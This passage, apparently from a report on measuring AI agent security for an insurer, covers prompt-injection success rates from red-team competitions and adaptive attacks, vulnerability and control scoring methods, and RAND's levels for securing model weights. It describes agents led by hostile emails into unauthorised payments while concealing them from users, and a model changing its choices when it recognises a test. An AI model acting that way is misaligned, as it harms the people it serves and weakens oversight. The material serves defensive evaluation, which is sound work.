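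The five tasks ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing files and demanding a ransom, so their average success rate is a poor guide to the likely damage. For the same reason, the insurer should report payments and disclosures separately.

Attempts also depend on each other because people react to earlier ones. A fraudster who studies each reply and improves the next email raises the chance of success over time, while an adjuster who blocks the sender after the third strange email ends the attack.

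### Correcting for a faulty judge

A bank statement shows whether a payment happened, but some harms take judgement to identify. A reply could paraphrase Brandt's medical letter without repeating its code word, so the insurer might use a language model to judge whether each reply discloses the letter's contents. Suppose this model marks 6 of 200 replies as disclosures, which is again 3 percent.

The correction uses the judge's detection rate, called sensitivity, and its specificity, the share of failed attacks that it marks as failures. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, show how these errors enter an attack success rate. On average, the observed rate equals the real successes that the judge catches plus the failed attacks that it wrongly marks as successes. Solving for the true rate gives:

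true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With an observed rate of 3 percent, a sensitivity of 90 percent and a specificity of 98 percent, the true rate is 0.01 / 0.88, or about 1.1 percent. About two-thirds of the marked replies would be false alarms.

When successes are rare, a small error in the specificity can change the corrected rate substantially. If the specificity were 99 percent, the true rate would be about 2.2 percent, and if it were 97 percent, the true rate would be zero. To estimate the specificity to within one percentage point, someone would have to check about 750 failed attacks by hand. The insurer would do better to have a person read all six marked replies, along with the usual sample of unmarked ones.

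### How the attacker's effort changes the rate

CAISI's tests also show how much the success rate depends on the work put into the attacks. The agent ran on an October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the most resistant models in AgentDojo, a public test framework with simulated office, travel, chat and banking tools. The framework's strongest built-in attack succeeded 11 percent of the time.

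CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks for this model using some of the office tasks, and tested them on others. The strongest new attack succeeded 81 percent of the time on the test tasks. The new attacks also worked in the other three environments, so an attacker may not need to know the details of a particular system.

Published defences show the same effect. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its own rules. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. The researchers adapted automated attacks to each defence, gave them ample computing power, and ran a competition with more than 500 people. Most of the defences then failed more than 90 percent of the time. Against two of them, a fixed set of attacks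 had succeeded as little as 1 percent of the time, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 95 percent of the time.

These results show that a determined attacker can break the defences, but they don't measure how often an ordinary fraudster would succeed. Nasr and colleagues deliberately did not limit computing power, and some of their methods require access to a model's internals. The insurer should still ask anyone selling a prompt-injection filter who designed the attacks used to measure its advertised rate, and whether those people knew how the filter works.

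A public competition tests models against many attackers at once. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on one run by the security company Gray Swan, with a $40,000 prize pool. Excluding duplicates, 464 participants made 271,588 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 attempts (3.2 percent) succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* emphasises that participants found at least one successful attack against every model.

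In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent carried out the harmful action and its final answer concealed this from the user. Software usually checked the action, and a language model scored the answer for concealment. About 16 percent of attempts made Gemini 2.5 Pro carry out the action, roughly twice its official attack success rate. The higher figure is the relevant one for the insurer, because an unauthorised payment costs the same whether or not the agent mentions it.

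Dziemian and colleagues describe their rates as an upper bound on an agent's vulnerability to a single message, because participants could see the conversation and knew which action to trigger. The bound holds only for attackers of similar skill, since the average includes attempts by beginners. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest rate, but participants still broke it in 13 of 37 scenarios. A later test reused 44 of the successful attacks on it against the other models, and they worked 44 to 81 percent of the time on each. A fraudster could therefore develop an attack on one model and use it against another.

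A tester with a limited budget should usually improve the attacks before sending more of them. Kaur gives the example of an attack that works 90 percent of the time on a weak system and 10 percent on a strong one. A single failure multiplies the odds that the system is strong by nine. With attacks that work 0.1 percent of the time on the weak system and 0.05 percent on the strong one, the tester would need about 4,400 failures to change the odds as much. An attack that works equally well on both systems doesn't help the tester tell them apart, however high its success rate.

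### Figures published in 2026

Developers report attack success rates in system cards, documents that describe how they tested a model. In its September 2026 card, Anthropic gives results for Claude Fable 5.1 on a benchmark that Gray Swan built from its competitions. It contains 1,804 attacks in 37 scenarios, chosen because they worked on many models. The table shows how often an attacker finds a successful attack within a given number of attempts:

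| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

Among models from other companies, the lowest attack success rate after 15 attempts was 9.2 percent, for Gemini 3.7 Flash, and most were between 24 and 53 percent. The gap between these and the Claude models is large, but the test conditions differed. Gray Swan tested the Claude models with Anthropic's standard misuse filters but without its specific protections against prompt injection. It tested the others, as Anthropic understands it, through their public services, which may have had extra safeguards. In 23 percent of Fable 5.1's runs, a filter passed the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, so Fable 5.1's result partly reflects that model. The attack success rate was about the same in those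 runs as in the others.

The benchmark's attacks were also fixed in advance, so Fable 5.1's 0.1 percent is more comparable to CAISI's 11 percent than to its 81 percent. Attacks written for Fable 5.1 would probably succeed more often.

Results also depend on what the agent does. After 15 attempts, the attack success rate for Fable 5.1 was 4.1 percent when it operated a computer through the screen, 0.3 percent in coding and 0.0 percent when it used other tools. The last category is the closest to the claims assistant. VentureBeat reports a wider gap for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. Attacks on it never succeeded in a restricted coding environment, but through a graphical interface they succeeded 17.8 percent of the time on the first attempt and 78.6 percent within 200 attempts. Additional safeguards reduced the 200-attempt rate to 57.1 percent.

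Anthropic announced Fable 5.2 on 9 November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026), so the figures for Fable 5.1 already describe an older model.

Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's audits of Mythos 5.2, the same model as Fable 5.2 but with fewer safeguards. In 43 percent of the audit transcripts, reviewers with tools for reading the model's internal state concluded that it had treated the situation as a test and let this influence a substantive choice. The audits examined general behaviour rather than prompt injection, and cheema criticises Anthropic for not saying how much the behaviour changed or in which direction. The insurer can reduce the problem by making its test emails look like ordinary claims, with realistic names, dates and photographs.

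### Why two published rates are rarely comparable

Attack success rates can differ because testers count different sets of attempts. The competition's 8,648 successes are 3.2 percent of all attempts but 12.8 percent of the 67,634 attempts that participants submitted for judging. If testers reported the first rate for one product and the second rate for another, a reader would think the second product was four times as vulnerable.

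Chouldechova and colleagues examine a study that reported success rates of 89 percent for its own jailbreak method and 31 percent for an older one. The new method had 392 tries at each harmful request, and only the most promising answer counted. The older method had one try with its final prompt. An attack with a 1 percent chance of success per try would succeed at least once in 392 independent tries about 98 percent of the time. The two rates therefore do not show which method is better.

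Chouldechova and colleagues sent each of a set of harmful requests to a Llama 2 model 50 times, without any jailbreak. The model gave at least one harmful answer to 83 percent of the requests. An earlier study, which used a different judge, had reported an 88 percent success rate for the best of 17 jailbreak methods on that model.

Using the same judge for both systems doesn't guarantee a fair comparison either. In an example from the same paper, two systems each have a true attack success rate of 50 percent, and the judge correctly classifies 80 percent of each system's answers. But it makes more false alarms on the first system and misses more successes on the second, so the observed rates are 60 and 46 percent respectively.

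When a model is tested can also affect its measured attack success rate. In an earlier Gray Swan competition with 22 models, OpenAI's o3 was added late, after participants had practised on the others. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) warns that this may have inflated o3's rate.

If the insurer wants to know whether a rival supplier's model would be harder to fool, it should put each model into the same test copy of the claims assistant, with the same instructions, tools and payment rules, and with the safeguards that each supplier would provide in production. The definition of success, the number of attempts and the judge must also stay the same, and a person should check the judge's errors separately for each model.

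The tester should put equal effort into attacking each model, say two days developing emails for each, and then send all the emails to both. If the tester developed every email on the current model, the rival would have an unfair advantage even though both models received the same emails.

The test must also be large enough to distinguish the two models. If 6 of 200 emails succeed against one model and 12 of 200 against the other, the difference is 3 percentage points, but its 95 percent interval runs from about −1 to 7 points, so the models could be equally vulnerable. If the true success rates were 3 and 6 percent, the insurer would need about 750 emails per model to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. The 1,500 emails would cost 75 euros at 5 cents each. The tester's time would cost more, because the calculation assumes 750 different wordings, not 40 sent about 19 times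 each.

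## Turning findings into scores

The insurer now has results from access tests, scans and a penetration test, and an estimate of how often hostile emails succeed. Its managers want to know what to fix first, whether the controls are improving and how much a repair is worth. These questions need different scores. A severity score rates one weakness, a control score rates the protections, and an expected loss is an estimate of what attacks will cost over a period.

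The penetration tester's main finding, that the payment software never checks for an invoice, can receive all three:

| What the score rates | Form of the result | Result for the missing invoice check |
|---|---|---|
| Severity of the weakness | A number from 0 to 10, with a band | 5.3, Medium |
| Strength of the control | A grade from 0 to 3 | 1, because only the model's instructions require an invoice |
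| Expected loss | Money per year | About 3,000 euros if nobody approves payments |

These three numbers can't be converted into one another. A severe weakness causes no loss in a year when nobody exploits it, and a weak control may protect something of little value. Readers of a single "risk score" need to know which of the three it is.

### How CVSS rates a weakness

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) is the usual severity scale for software flaws. Version 4.0 has four groups of metrics. Base metrics describe the flaw itself, threat metrics cover whether attackers exploit it, environmental metrics adjust for one organisation's system, and supplemental metrics add information such as a danger to human safety. The Hacker News' *CVSS 4.0 Vulnerability Scoring System* (2023) explains the labels for which groups a score includes. CVSS-B covers only the base metrics, while CVSS-BTE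 adds the threat and environmental metrics.

For the base score, an assessor chooses values for eleven metrics. Five describe how hard the attack is, including the privileges it needs and whether another person must act. Sophos' *Prioritizing patching* lists the other six, which rate the damage to confidentiality, integrity and availability as high, low or none, once for the vulnerable system and once for systems beyond it.

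The CVSS scale rests on expert opinion. The *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023) describes how FIRST, the non-profit that maintains CVSS, grouped 15 million possible combinations of values into 270 sets. Experts compared examples from the sets, and FIRST used their answers to rank the sets from least to most severe. A score is therefore a place in a ranking, and a flaw that scores 8 isn't twice as bad as one that scores 4.

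FIRST also stresses that the base score measures severity, not risk. As of 2024, the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) assessed only the base metrics, so an organisation that copies its scores still has to consider threat and environment itself.

The missing invoice check has no published score because the weakness lies in how the insurer set up its own tools, so the assessor has to choose the values. The attack works over the network, is simple, and needs no special conditions or help from another person. The attacker needs only an insurance policy, and the damage to the integrity of the payment system is limited. Together, these values give a score of 5.3.

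The score leaves out much of what the tester learned. CVSS has no metric for how often an attack works, so an email that succeeds 3 percent of the time gets the same base score as one that succeeds 80 percent of the time. It also rates only the damage from exploiting a flaw once, although a fraudster can repeat the 90-euro payment.

If the same email succeeded against the insurer's handbook search, it would only produce a wrong answer about holiday leave. CVSS can express the difference through its environmental metrics and its ratings of the impact on other systems, but only if the assessor knows which tools the agent can access.

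### OWASP's scoring system for agents

OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) starts with the CVSS 4.0 base score and raises it according to what the agent can do. Ken Huang (2026), in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*, dates the current version to 19 March. AIVSS uses two equations:

uplift = (10 − CVSS base score) × (factor sum / 10) × threat multiplier

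AIVSS score = (CVSS base score + uplift) × mitigation factor

The factor sum adds the scores of ten properties of the agent, each scored 0, 0.5 or 1. The threat multiplier is 1 if attackers already exploit the weakness, 0.97 if a working demonstration exists and 0.5 if the weakness is only theoretical. The mitigation factor is 1 for weak or absent mitigations, 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong, validated ones.

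Two careful assessors could score the missing invoice check like this:

| Factor | The claims assistant | Assessor 1 | Assessor 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Makes small payments without a person | 1 | 1 |
| Tools | Can read and write, within a limited set | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Language | The wording of an email can lead directly to a payment | 1 | 1 |
| Context | Uses little beyond the email and the claim files | 0.5 | 0 |
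| Non-determinism | Varies from run to run, though some checks limit the results | 1 | 0.5 |
| Opacity | Logs show inputs and outputs but not reasons | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Persistence | Old emails stay in the claim files | 1 | 0 |
| Identity | Always uses the same account | 0 | 0 |
| Multi-agent | Takes no instructions from other agents | 0 | 0 |
| Self-modification | Cannot change its own settings | 0 | 0 |
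| **Factor sum** | | **5.5** | **3.5** |

The tester's emails count as a working demonstration, and no effective mitigation stopped this attack. Assessor 1 therefore calculates an uplift of 4.7 × 0.55 × 0.97, or 2.5, for a score of 7.8 (High). Assessor 2 gets 6.9 (Medium). They disagree about persistence because the claim files are the insurer's records but also serve as the assistant's memory. The scoring guide mentions this kind of stored database under long-term memory, which supports Assessor 1's view, but it doesn't specify who must own the records.

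In one of the ten findings that OWASP works through, an attacker gradually shifts the goal of an online assistant over a long conversation. The CVSS base score is only 2.1, but the agent's properties raise it to 7.1. OWASP's advice for an increase this large, which also makes sense for the insurer, is to restrict the agent's autonomy, tools or memory, because patching the underlying flaw would barely reduce the risk.

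The same example shows how easily an assessor can misapply the CVSS part. The example rates user interaction as active because the attacker has to hold a conversation with the assistant. But CVSS counts only interaction by someone other than the attacker, so the correct value would give a higher base score.

Seven of the ten findings are rated Critical, compared with three on their CVSS base scores. OWASP tells users to treat scores within a band as equal, so the seven would tie for top priority. The examples describe serious attacks, and an ordinary list of findings may have a wider spread of scores. But an insurer that can fix only two problems this month needs another criterion to choose among tied findings, such as whether an outsider can reach the weakness.

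The second equation multiplies the whole sum by the mitigation factor, so strong mitigations can push the result below the CVSS score, even though OWASP describes that score as a floor. In one example with a base score of 9.4 and an AIVSS score of 9.9, a factor of 0.67 would reduce the result to 6.6. OWASP calls the 0.67 provisional and plans to adjust it as organisations report how well their mitigations work.

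### Maturity questionnaires and the evidence cap

A weighted questionnaire rates controls across a whole organisation. Each answer earns points, and the average, weighted by topic, becomes a grade. SANS Institute, which sells security training, publishes a typical example, *How mature is your AI security posture?* (2026). Its five stages describe the organisation, whereas OWASP's governance levels grade the supervision of one workflow.

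The questionnaire has fifteen questions in three groups. "Protect" covers the security of AI systems, "Utilize" the use of AI in security work, and "Govern" policy and oversight. For the question on adversarial testing, an organisation reaches stage 2 if its ordinary penetration tests cover AI systems but not in depth, and stage 4 if it has a dedicated AI red team and automated tests. The respondent chooses an industry profile, which sets the weights of the three groups.

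The SANS Institute caps any claim without documented evidence at stage 2. Suppose the insurer's managers answer the five Protect questions with 3, 3, 4, 3 and 4, an average of 3.4. They can produce evidence for only two of the 3s, the inventory and the penetration test report, so the other three answers drop to 2 and the average falls to 2.4.

The cap is a good rule, but a policy counts as evidence under it, so the insurer could raise an answer above stage 2 by writing down what it intends to do. An assessor should ask for a setting or a log before accepting stage 3.

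Two further rules limit the effect of averaging. The overall stage can be at most one above the Govern stage, and at most one above the stage of the lowest group. For example, a company might be at stage 4 in Protect, 4 in Utilize and 1 in Govern, with weights of 40, 25 and 35 percent respectively. Its weighted average is 2.95, but the rules limit it to stage 2. The second rule alone would give the same result, since Govern can never be below the lowest group.

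The Utilize questions are a poor guide to the claims assistant's security. Buying an AI tool that sorts security alerts could raise the insurer's stage even though a fraudster could still obtain 90 euros by email. The five Protect answers are more useful to the insurer than the overall stage.

### A rule-based method for scoring controls

*A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (Huang, Halak and Kang, 2026) replaces the average with fixed rules. The software always produces the same result from the same files and rules, and a reader can trace each result to the file it is based on.

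An assessor first freezes a copy of the system and scores up to 62 controls from 0 to 3. Each control has a written scale and a list of files to inspect. For limits on how often users can send requests, 0 means no limit, 1 a fixed limit, 2 a separate limit for each customer and 3 a limit that adapts to behaviour. If the assessor finds no evidence, the control scores 0.

The software then combines the controls into the mitigations that MITRE ATLAS lists for each attack technique. People decide beforehand which controls are mandatory for a mitigation and which are compensating. The weakest mandatory control limits the mitigation, while the strongest compensating control earns the credit for its group:

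mitigation strength = min(lowest mandatory score, highest compensating score)

An empty group counts as 3. The word "compensating" is slightly misleading, because a strong compensating control can make up for another compensating control but never for a weak mandatory one.

For each technique, people also decide which mitigations are core, meaning that they block the attack directly, and which are optional. The software assigns the highest feasibility level whose condition holds:

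| Feasibility of the attack | Condition |
|---|---|
| 3 | At least one core mitigation has strength 0 |
| 2 | A core mitigation has strength 1, or an optional one has strength 0 |
| 1 | A core mitigation has strength 2, or an optional one has strength 1 |
| 0 | Every core mitigation has strength 3 and every optional one at least 2 |

Suppose the insurer applies these rules to its limits on payments. The account check and the invoice requirement are mandatory and score 3 and 1. Staff approval and an alert for unusual payments are compensating and score 2 and 0. The lowest mandatory score is 1 and the highest compensating score is 2, so the mitigation has a strength of 1. If it is a core mitigation and all the others are strong, the feasibility of the attack is 2.

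Over the next year the insurer improves staff approval and the alert to 3 each. But a programmer shortens the model's instructions and deletes the line about invoices, which lowers that control's score to 0. The four scores are now 3, 0, 3 and 3. Because a mandatory control is missing, under the rules the mitigation now has strength 0 and feasibility rises to 3. The average score has still risen from 1.5 to 2.25, so a manager who saw only the average would think the insurer had become safer.

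Huang and colleagues used a solver, a program that searches all allowed inputs for a counterexample, to check that the rules behave as intended. It found no case where the software failed to give an answer or where strengthening a control made an attack more feasible. All 302 checks passed. The checks prove that the software follows its rules, but they can't show that the rules match what attackers can do.

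### Results on five open-source projects

Huang and colleagues applied the method to five public AI projects. They used only 15 of the 62 controls, because evidence for the others rarely appears in public code. These 15 controls affected 54 attack techniques.

To calculate a project's index, the researchers multiplied each technique's feasibility by its impact and added up the results. The system's owner should rate impact from 0 to 3, but the researchers didn't know how anyone used these projects, so they set every impact to 2, which makes the highest possible index 324. They then recalculated each index with up to eight controls set to 3, without changing the software.

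| Project | Index before | Index after | Techniques at feasibility 3 before | Techniques at feasibility 3 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KServe | 198 | 184 | 19 | 19 |
| vLLM | 232 | 210 | 25 | 25 |
| Ultralytics | 298 | 256 | 42 | 38 |
| TorchServe | 268 | 230 | 30 | 25 |
| Cassava example | 324 | 266 | 54 | 43 |

KServe, which runs models on servers, improved by 7 percent on the index, but all 19 techniques rated most feasible kept that rating because they depended on core controls outside the group that the team had raised. In every project, at least one technique stayed at feasibility 3.

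The team also made real changes to copies of KServe and vLLM, adding an automatically generated list of software components and a code scan. In each project, one of the 54 techniques dropped from feasibility 1 to 0. The effect is small, but anyone can inspect the changes that caused it.

The rules people choose affect the scores more than these improvements do. When the researchers treated every control as mandatory, all five projects scored 324 both before and after the simulated improvements. When they let any control substitute for any other, KServe scored 192 before the improvements. The choice of rules could change KServe's index by 132 points, while raising the eight controls changed it by 14. In the insurer's example, the scores 3, 0, 3 and 3 produce a feasibility of 3 under the original rules and 0 if any control can substitute for another, so someone has to justify in writing why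 the invoice requirement is mandatory.

Another limit is that the method gives every technique the same impact, so one that slows a website down counts as much as one that steals every file. The method also does not estimate probabilities. A feasibility of 3 means that a core defence is missing, but does not indicate whether anyone will attack this year.

The paper also reports how far assessors agreed. A second person scored the 15 controls for two of the projects using the same files. The two assessors gave identical scores in 18 of 30 cases (60 percent) and differed by more than one level in only one case. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect, was 0.41. A version that penalises large disagreements more than small ones gave 0.73.

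Huang and colleagues conclude that such differences are unlikely to dominate the results, because most are only one level. This is too optimistic for a method in which a zero counts so heavily. In seven of the twelve disagreements, only one assessor gave a 0, which can decide whether feasibility is 3 if the control is mandatory for a core mitigation. Two assessors and two projects are also a small sample. The insurer could have two people score the same controls independently and discuss every case in which only one of them gives a 0.

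### Expected loss

A loss estimate answers the managers' question about money. SANS Institute places quantitative methods such as FAIR, which breaks a risk into how often losses occur and how large they are, at stage 4 of its five stages. The basic calculation needs no special method. Suppose fraudsters run four campaigns a year against the claims assistant and send 50 emails in each. If 3 percent of the emails succeed, as in the earlier test, and each success takes 500 euros, the expected loss is:

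4 × 50 × 0.03 × 500 = 3,000 euros a year

With the two ends of the interval around the 3 percent, the result runs from 1,400 to 6,400 euros.

Only the success rate comes from a test. The numbers of campaigns and emails are guesses, and the range does not reflect how uncertain they are. Twelve campaigns would cost 9,000 euros, well above the upper end of the range. Searching old emails for hostile text would help the insurer estimate both numbers better.

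The 500 euros is also an assumption. It is the maximum for one payment, but the insurer now requires staff approval from 100 euros. If approvers catch every false claim they review and fraudsters ask for 90 euros instead, the expected loss falls to 540 euros a year. Approval then saves 2,460 euros a year, but it takes an hour and a half of staff time a day, which costs 15,000 euros at 40 euros an hour over 250 working days. On these figures, the insurer should abolish approval.

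That conclusion would be wrong if the average comes from rare, large losses. In the earlier test, two of 40 wordings each worked three times out of five and the others never worked. If each campaign uses one wording chosen at random, it has a 5 percent chance of taking 15,000 euros and otherwise takes nothing. The average is still 3,000 euros a year, but about 81 percent of years would bring no loss, and most of the others would bring a loss of 15,000 euros. A fraudster who already knew an effective wording would take 15,000 euros in every campaign, or more by sending more than 50 emails. A cap on total payments would limit this loss and take very little staff time.

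The sum also counts only the payments, leaving out harms such as a leaked medical letter, an investigation, a fine, or delays for honest claimants while the assistant is offline. Suppose the insurer adds a 1 percent yearly chance of a leak that costs 2 million euros. This adds 20,000 euros to the expected loss, almost seven times the figure for payments, but no test supports the leak's assumed probability or cost. The insurer should keep the two estimates separate so that a guess about leaks doesn't outweigh a figure based partly on measurement.

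### Ranking 131,625 assets

Large organisations have too many servers, accounts and databases to calculate a loss for each one, so some vendors combine severity and business importance in a single ranking instead. *AI Native Asset Intelligence* (Engelberg, Goldberg and colleagues, 2026) tested such a ranking on one company's 131,625 resources from 15 vendors. The researchers work for Sola Security, which also produced the benchmark for agents that check access rights. The resources are mostly cloud servers, accounts and stored data, and the study doesn't rate AI systems specifically.

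The score runs from 0 to 1. An asset's exposure is the higher of two numbers, one for faulty settings and one for known attack paths. The software multiplies the exposure by a factor for the asset's importance, which can raise or lower the result by a limited percentage. An important asset with no exposure therefore stays low in the ranking. Language models help judge how serious a fault is for a particular asset, but fixed formulas calculate the final score.

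The analysis covered the 39,304 of the 131,625 resources that had at least one failed check or attack path. Only eight had an attack path, so the study provides little evidence of how well that part of the score works.

The results depend heavily on settings that people choose. With importance at its strongest setting, the share of resources rated critical ranged from 0 to 2 percent, depending on the weights for different faults. In the paper's worked example, a publicly writable storage folder with one attack path scores 0.925, which is critical. The example uses 0.6 for the setting that controls how quickly attack paths raise the score, but the experiments use 7 as their baseline. With 7, the same formulas give the folder about 0.74, which is medium.

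Engelberg and colleagues had no incident records, so they couldn't test whether attackers compromise high-scoring assets more often. Their experiments show that the formulas respond to changes as designed. A buyer of such a tool could run it with several sets of weights and start with the assets that rank near the top every time. A better test would compare last year's ranking with the assets that attackers or penetration testers have reached since.

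### False precision, gaming and hidden gaps

A percentage can look more exact than the judgements behind it. In the agreement test by Huang and colleagues, one assessor's 15 scores for KServe add up to 16 of 45 points and the other's add up to 19, or 36 and 42 percent. If the insurer's score rose from 36 to 42 percent in a year, a new assessor could account for the whole change. Matching totals don't prove agreement either, since both assessors gave vLLM 12 points but disagreed about four of its controls. OWASP warns against averaging AIVSS scores because the difference in harm between a 5 and a 6 isn't the same as between a 9 and a 10.

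Teams also have an incentive to game scores once decisions depend on them. OWASP recommends that high-risk agents pass an approval checkpoint before release. If the insurer blocks release over any finding rated High, the team that built the assistant has a reason to call its mitigations partial instead of weak. That choice lowers the first assessor's score from 7.8 to 6.5, which is Medium. Someone outside the team should set the mitigation factor, and only after a test has shown that the mitigation works.

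Evidence can also be easy to manufacture. For ten of the 15 controls that Huang and colleagues tested, an assessor may use only documentation files, such as a project's introduction or security notes. A developer could raise those scores by writing a page of text.

A total score is most dangerous when it improves while a route to serious harm stays open. The insurer met 60 of the 82 control objectives that apply to the claims assistant, or 73 percent. If it completes ten missing policies and training records, its share will rise to 85 percent, enough to clear a pass mark of 80 percent, but the 90-euro emails will still work.

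The insurer can avoid the problem by setting conditions the assistant must meet whatever its total score. For example, the assistant would fail as long as any tested route lets an outsider obtain an unauthorised payment or another claimant's file. Managers can still use the percentage to see how much other work remains, but the assistant would pass only after a retest in which the payment software refuses every claim without an invoice.

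## Comparing organisations and checking their claims

The insurer can test its own payment software, but it can't attack its model supplier's data centre or question the supplier's staff. It has to choose between suppliers based on what outsiders have found and what the suppliers are willing to show. The best-known scale for comparing AI developers rates only how well they protect their model weights.

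### RAND's five security levels

Nevo, Karpur and colleagues introduced the scale in *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the US research organisation RAND. Each level corresponds to the strongest attacker that a developer could probably stop:

| Level | Attacker | Rough size of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One capable person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for an easy target | One professional, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
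| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state services | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion |

The attacker's budget is ten or a hundred times larger at each level than at the one below, so a developer one level short of its goal may still be far from reaching it.

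Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights* summarises the RAND report, which the company's chief executive co-wrote. The researchers identified 38 attack routes, estimated how feasible each was for each kind of attacker, and recommended a preliminary set of protections for each security level. Hogan Lovells' *Picking AI's Brain* explains that the routes fall into nine categories, including running unauthorised code, compromising existing credentials, physical break-ins, tampering with suppliers' products, and bribing or planting staff. A developer that left even one route open to a crime syndicate would fall short of SL3.

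The lower levels mostly require familiar practices, such as installing updates promptly. SL3 also requires a developer to keep the weights in a few closely monitored places, limit who can reach them and watch for dishonest insiders. SL5 requires measures such as completely isolated networks and hardware that physically limits how fast data can leave. In 2024, RAND thought developers could not reach SL5 without help from national security agencies.

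Limiting the speed of outgoing data slows the theft of model weights because the files are large. At 100 megabits per second, a thief needs about 44 hours to copy two terabytes. At 10 megabits per second, the same theft takes more than 18 days, which gives the developer much longer to notice.

Later work has extended the scale. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* turns the top level into requirements for AI data centres. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* applies the approach to research ideas, which someone can steal by overhearing a short conversation. It lists 44 attack routes and defines five separate "insight security levels". A developer could therefore have different levels for its weights and its research, and a customer should ask which one a supplier means.

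Neither scale covers customers' data. The intruder at Together AI took stored prompts, and the attacker at Phala read requests during processing, so protecting the weights would not have prevented either loss. A supplier hosting a model whose weights anyone can download has no weights to keep secret, but it still holds the insurer's claim data.

### The December 2026 report on OpenAI and Anthropic

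On 4 December 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that security assessments had placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. It cited two people who knew the results, according to Georgakopoulos's *Σοβαρά κενά κυβερνοασφάλειας στα μοντέλα AI των OpenAI και Anthropic* (2026). Both companies could therefore probably stop most criminals but not a determined state. As ynet's *חשש בארה"ב* (2026) explains, a state that stole the weights could run the models without the developers' supervision and without some of their safeguards.

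The newspaper also quoted Brianna Rosen, who once worked at the White House National Security Council and has examined both companies' security. She said they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". Secondary accounts are less consistent. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) puts the companies "below" level 3 in the summary but "at or below" it in the text. The difference matters when assessing protection against criminals and insiders, whom SL3 should stop. It doesn't matter for states, since none of these accounts puts either company at SL4.

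Little is known about how the assessors reached their ratings. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, reports Anthropic's reply that RAND carried out the assessments without access to the company's internal systems. Reuters could not verify the newspaper's account, and neither company immediately answered its request for comment. Without the dates, the evidence and the rating for each attack route, outsiders cannot repeat the assessment or tell which weakness kept a company from a higher level.

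Anthropic's objection is serious, because a reviewer without access has to guess who can copy the weights and whether the company would notice, and could be wrong in either direction. But the company's own documents support the main conclusion. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic said its protections did not cover state attackers with capabilities such as "novel zero-day attack chains". *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security practitioner's reading of the next edition, notes that Anthropic again excluded such attackers and said no frontier developer met that standard.

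Anthropic's stronger set of protections, ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3), is easily confused with RAND's SL3. RAND's SL3 includes insider threats, but ASL-3 excludes "sophisticated insiders", which Anthropic defines as people who have lasting access to systems that process the weights, or who can request temporary access. Anthropic could therefore fully meet its own standard and still be just below SL3, which fits what the newspaper's sources said.

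OpenAI's public statements are harder to compare with the scale. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the company as saying that it takes protecting its technology, data and people "seriously". The statement names no attacker, so no test could show it to be false. Constantin also reports that OpenAI has hired from the CIA and separated public from private meeting rooms, while Anthropic vets staff and monitors them for insider risk. These measures address real attack routes, since Anthropic told investors that people using false identities had already applied for jobs there. But they don't show whether a planted employee could reach the weights.

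Reaching a higher level would slow the companies down. According to Mehta, Rosen said they would have to isolate systems from outside networks, tighten supply-chain controls and restrict what employees can access. Each of these measures makes research less convenient, and a company that adopts them alone may fall behind its rivals. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, argued that the labs should "be required to do a lot more".

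### What laws and policies require

Two of the main rules for frontier developers don't require a RAND level, so a developer can comply with either by setting itself a modest goal and meeting it. California's SB 53, signed in 2025, requires large developers to publish how they secure the weights of unreleased models, and the state can fine a developer that doesn't follow its published framework. The EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for the companies that sign it to state which attackers their security should stop.

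The companies' policies are easier to change than laws. Anthropic (2023) describes its Responsible Scaling Policy, the source of the ASL levels, as voluntary. Three new versions of it took effect between late April and early July 2026. A customer who relies on a promise in one of these policies should save a copy of the current version and check whether later versions still contain the promise.

In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) proposed legislation that would count any unauthorised copying of a covered model's weights as a critical safety incident. SB 53 counts such a theft only if it leads to death or injury. That condition is a poor fit for espionage, because a state that steals weights has a strong incentive to use them secretly.

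Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, compared four ways to raise developers' security:

| Approach | Who checks | Security achieved | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards enforced by government | Inspectors and government penetration testers | High | Highest cost to developers |
| Authorisation for federal use | Outside assessors | Medium | Covers only companies that want federal business |
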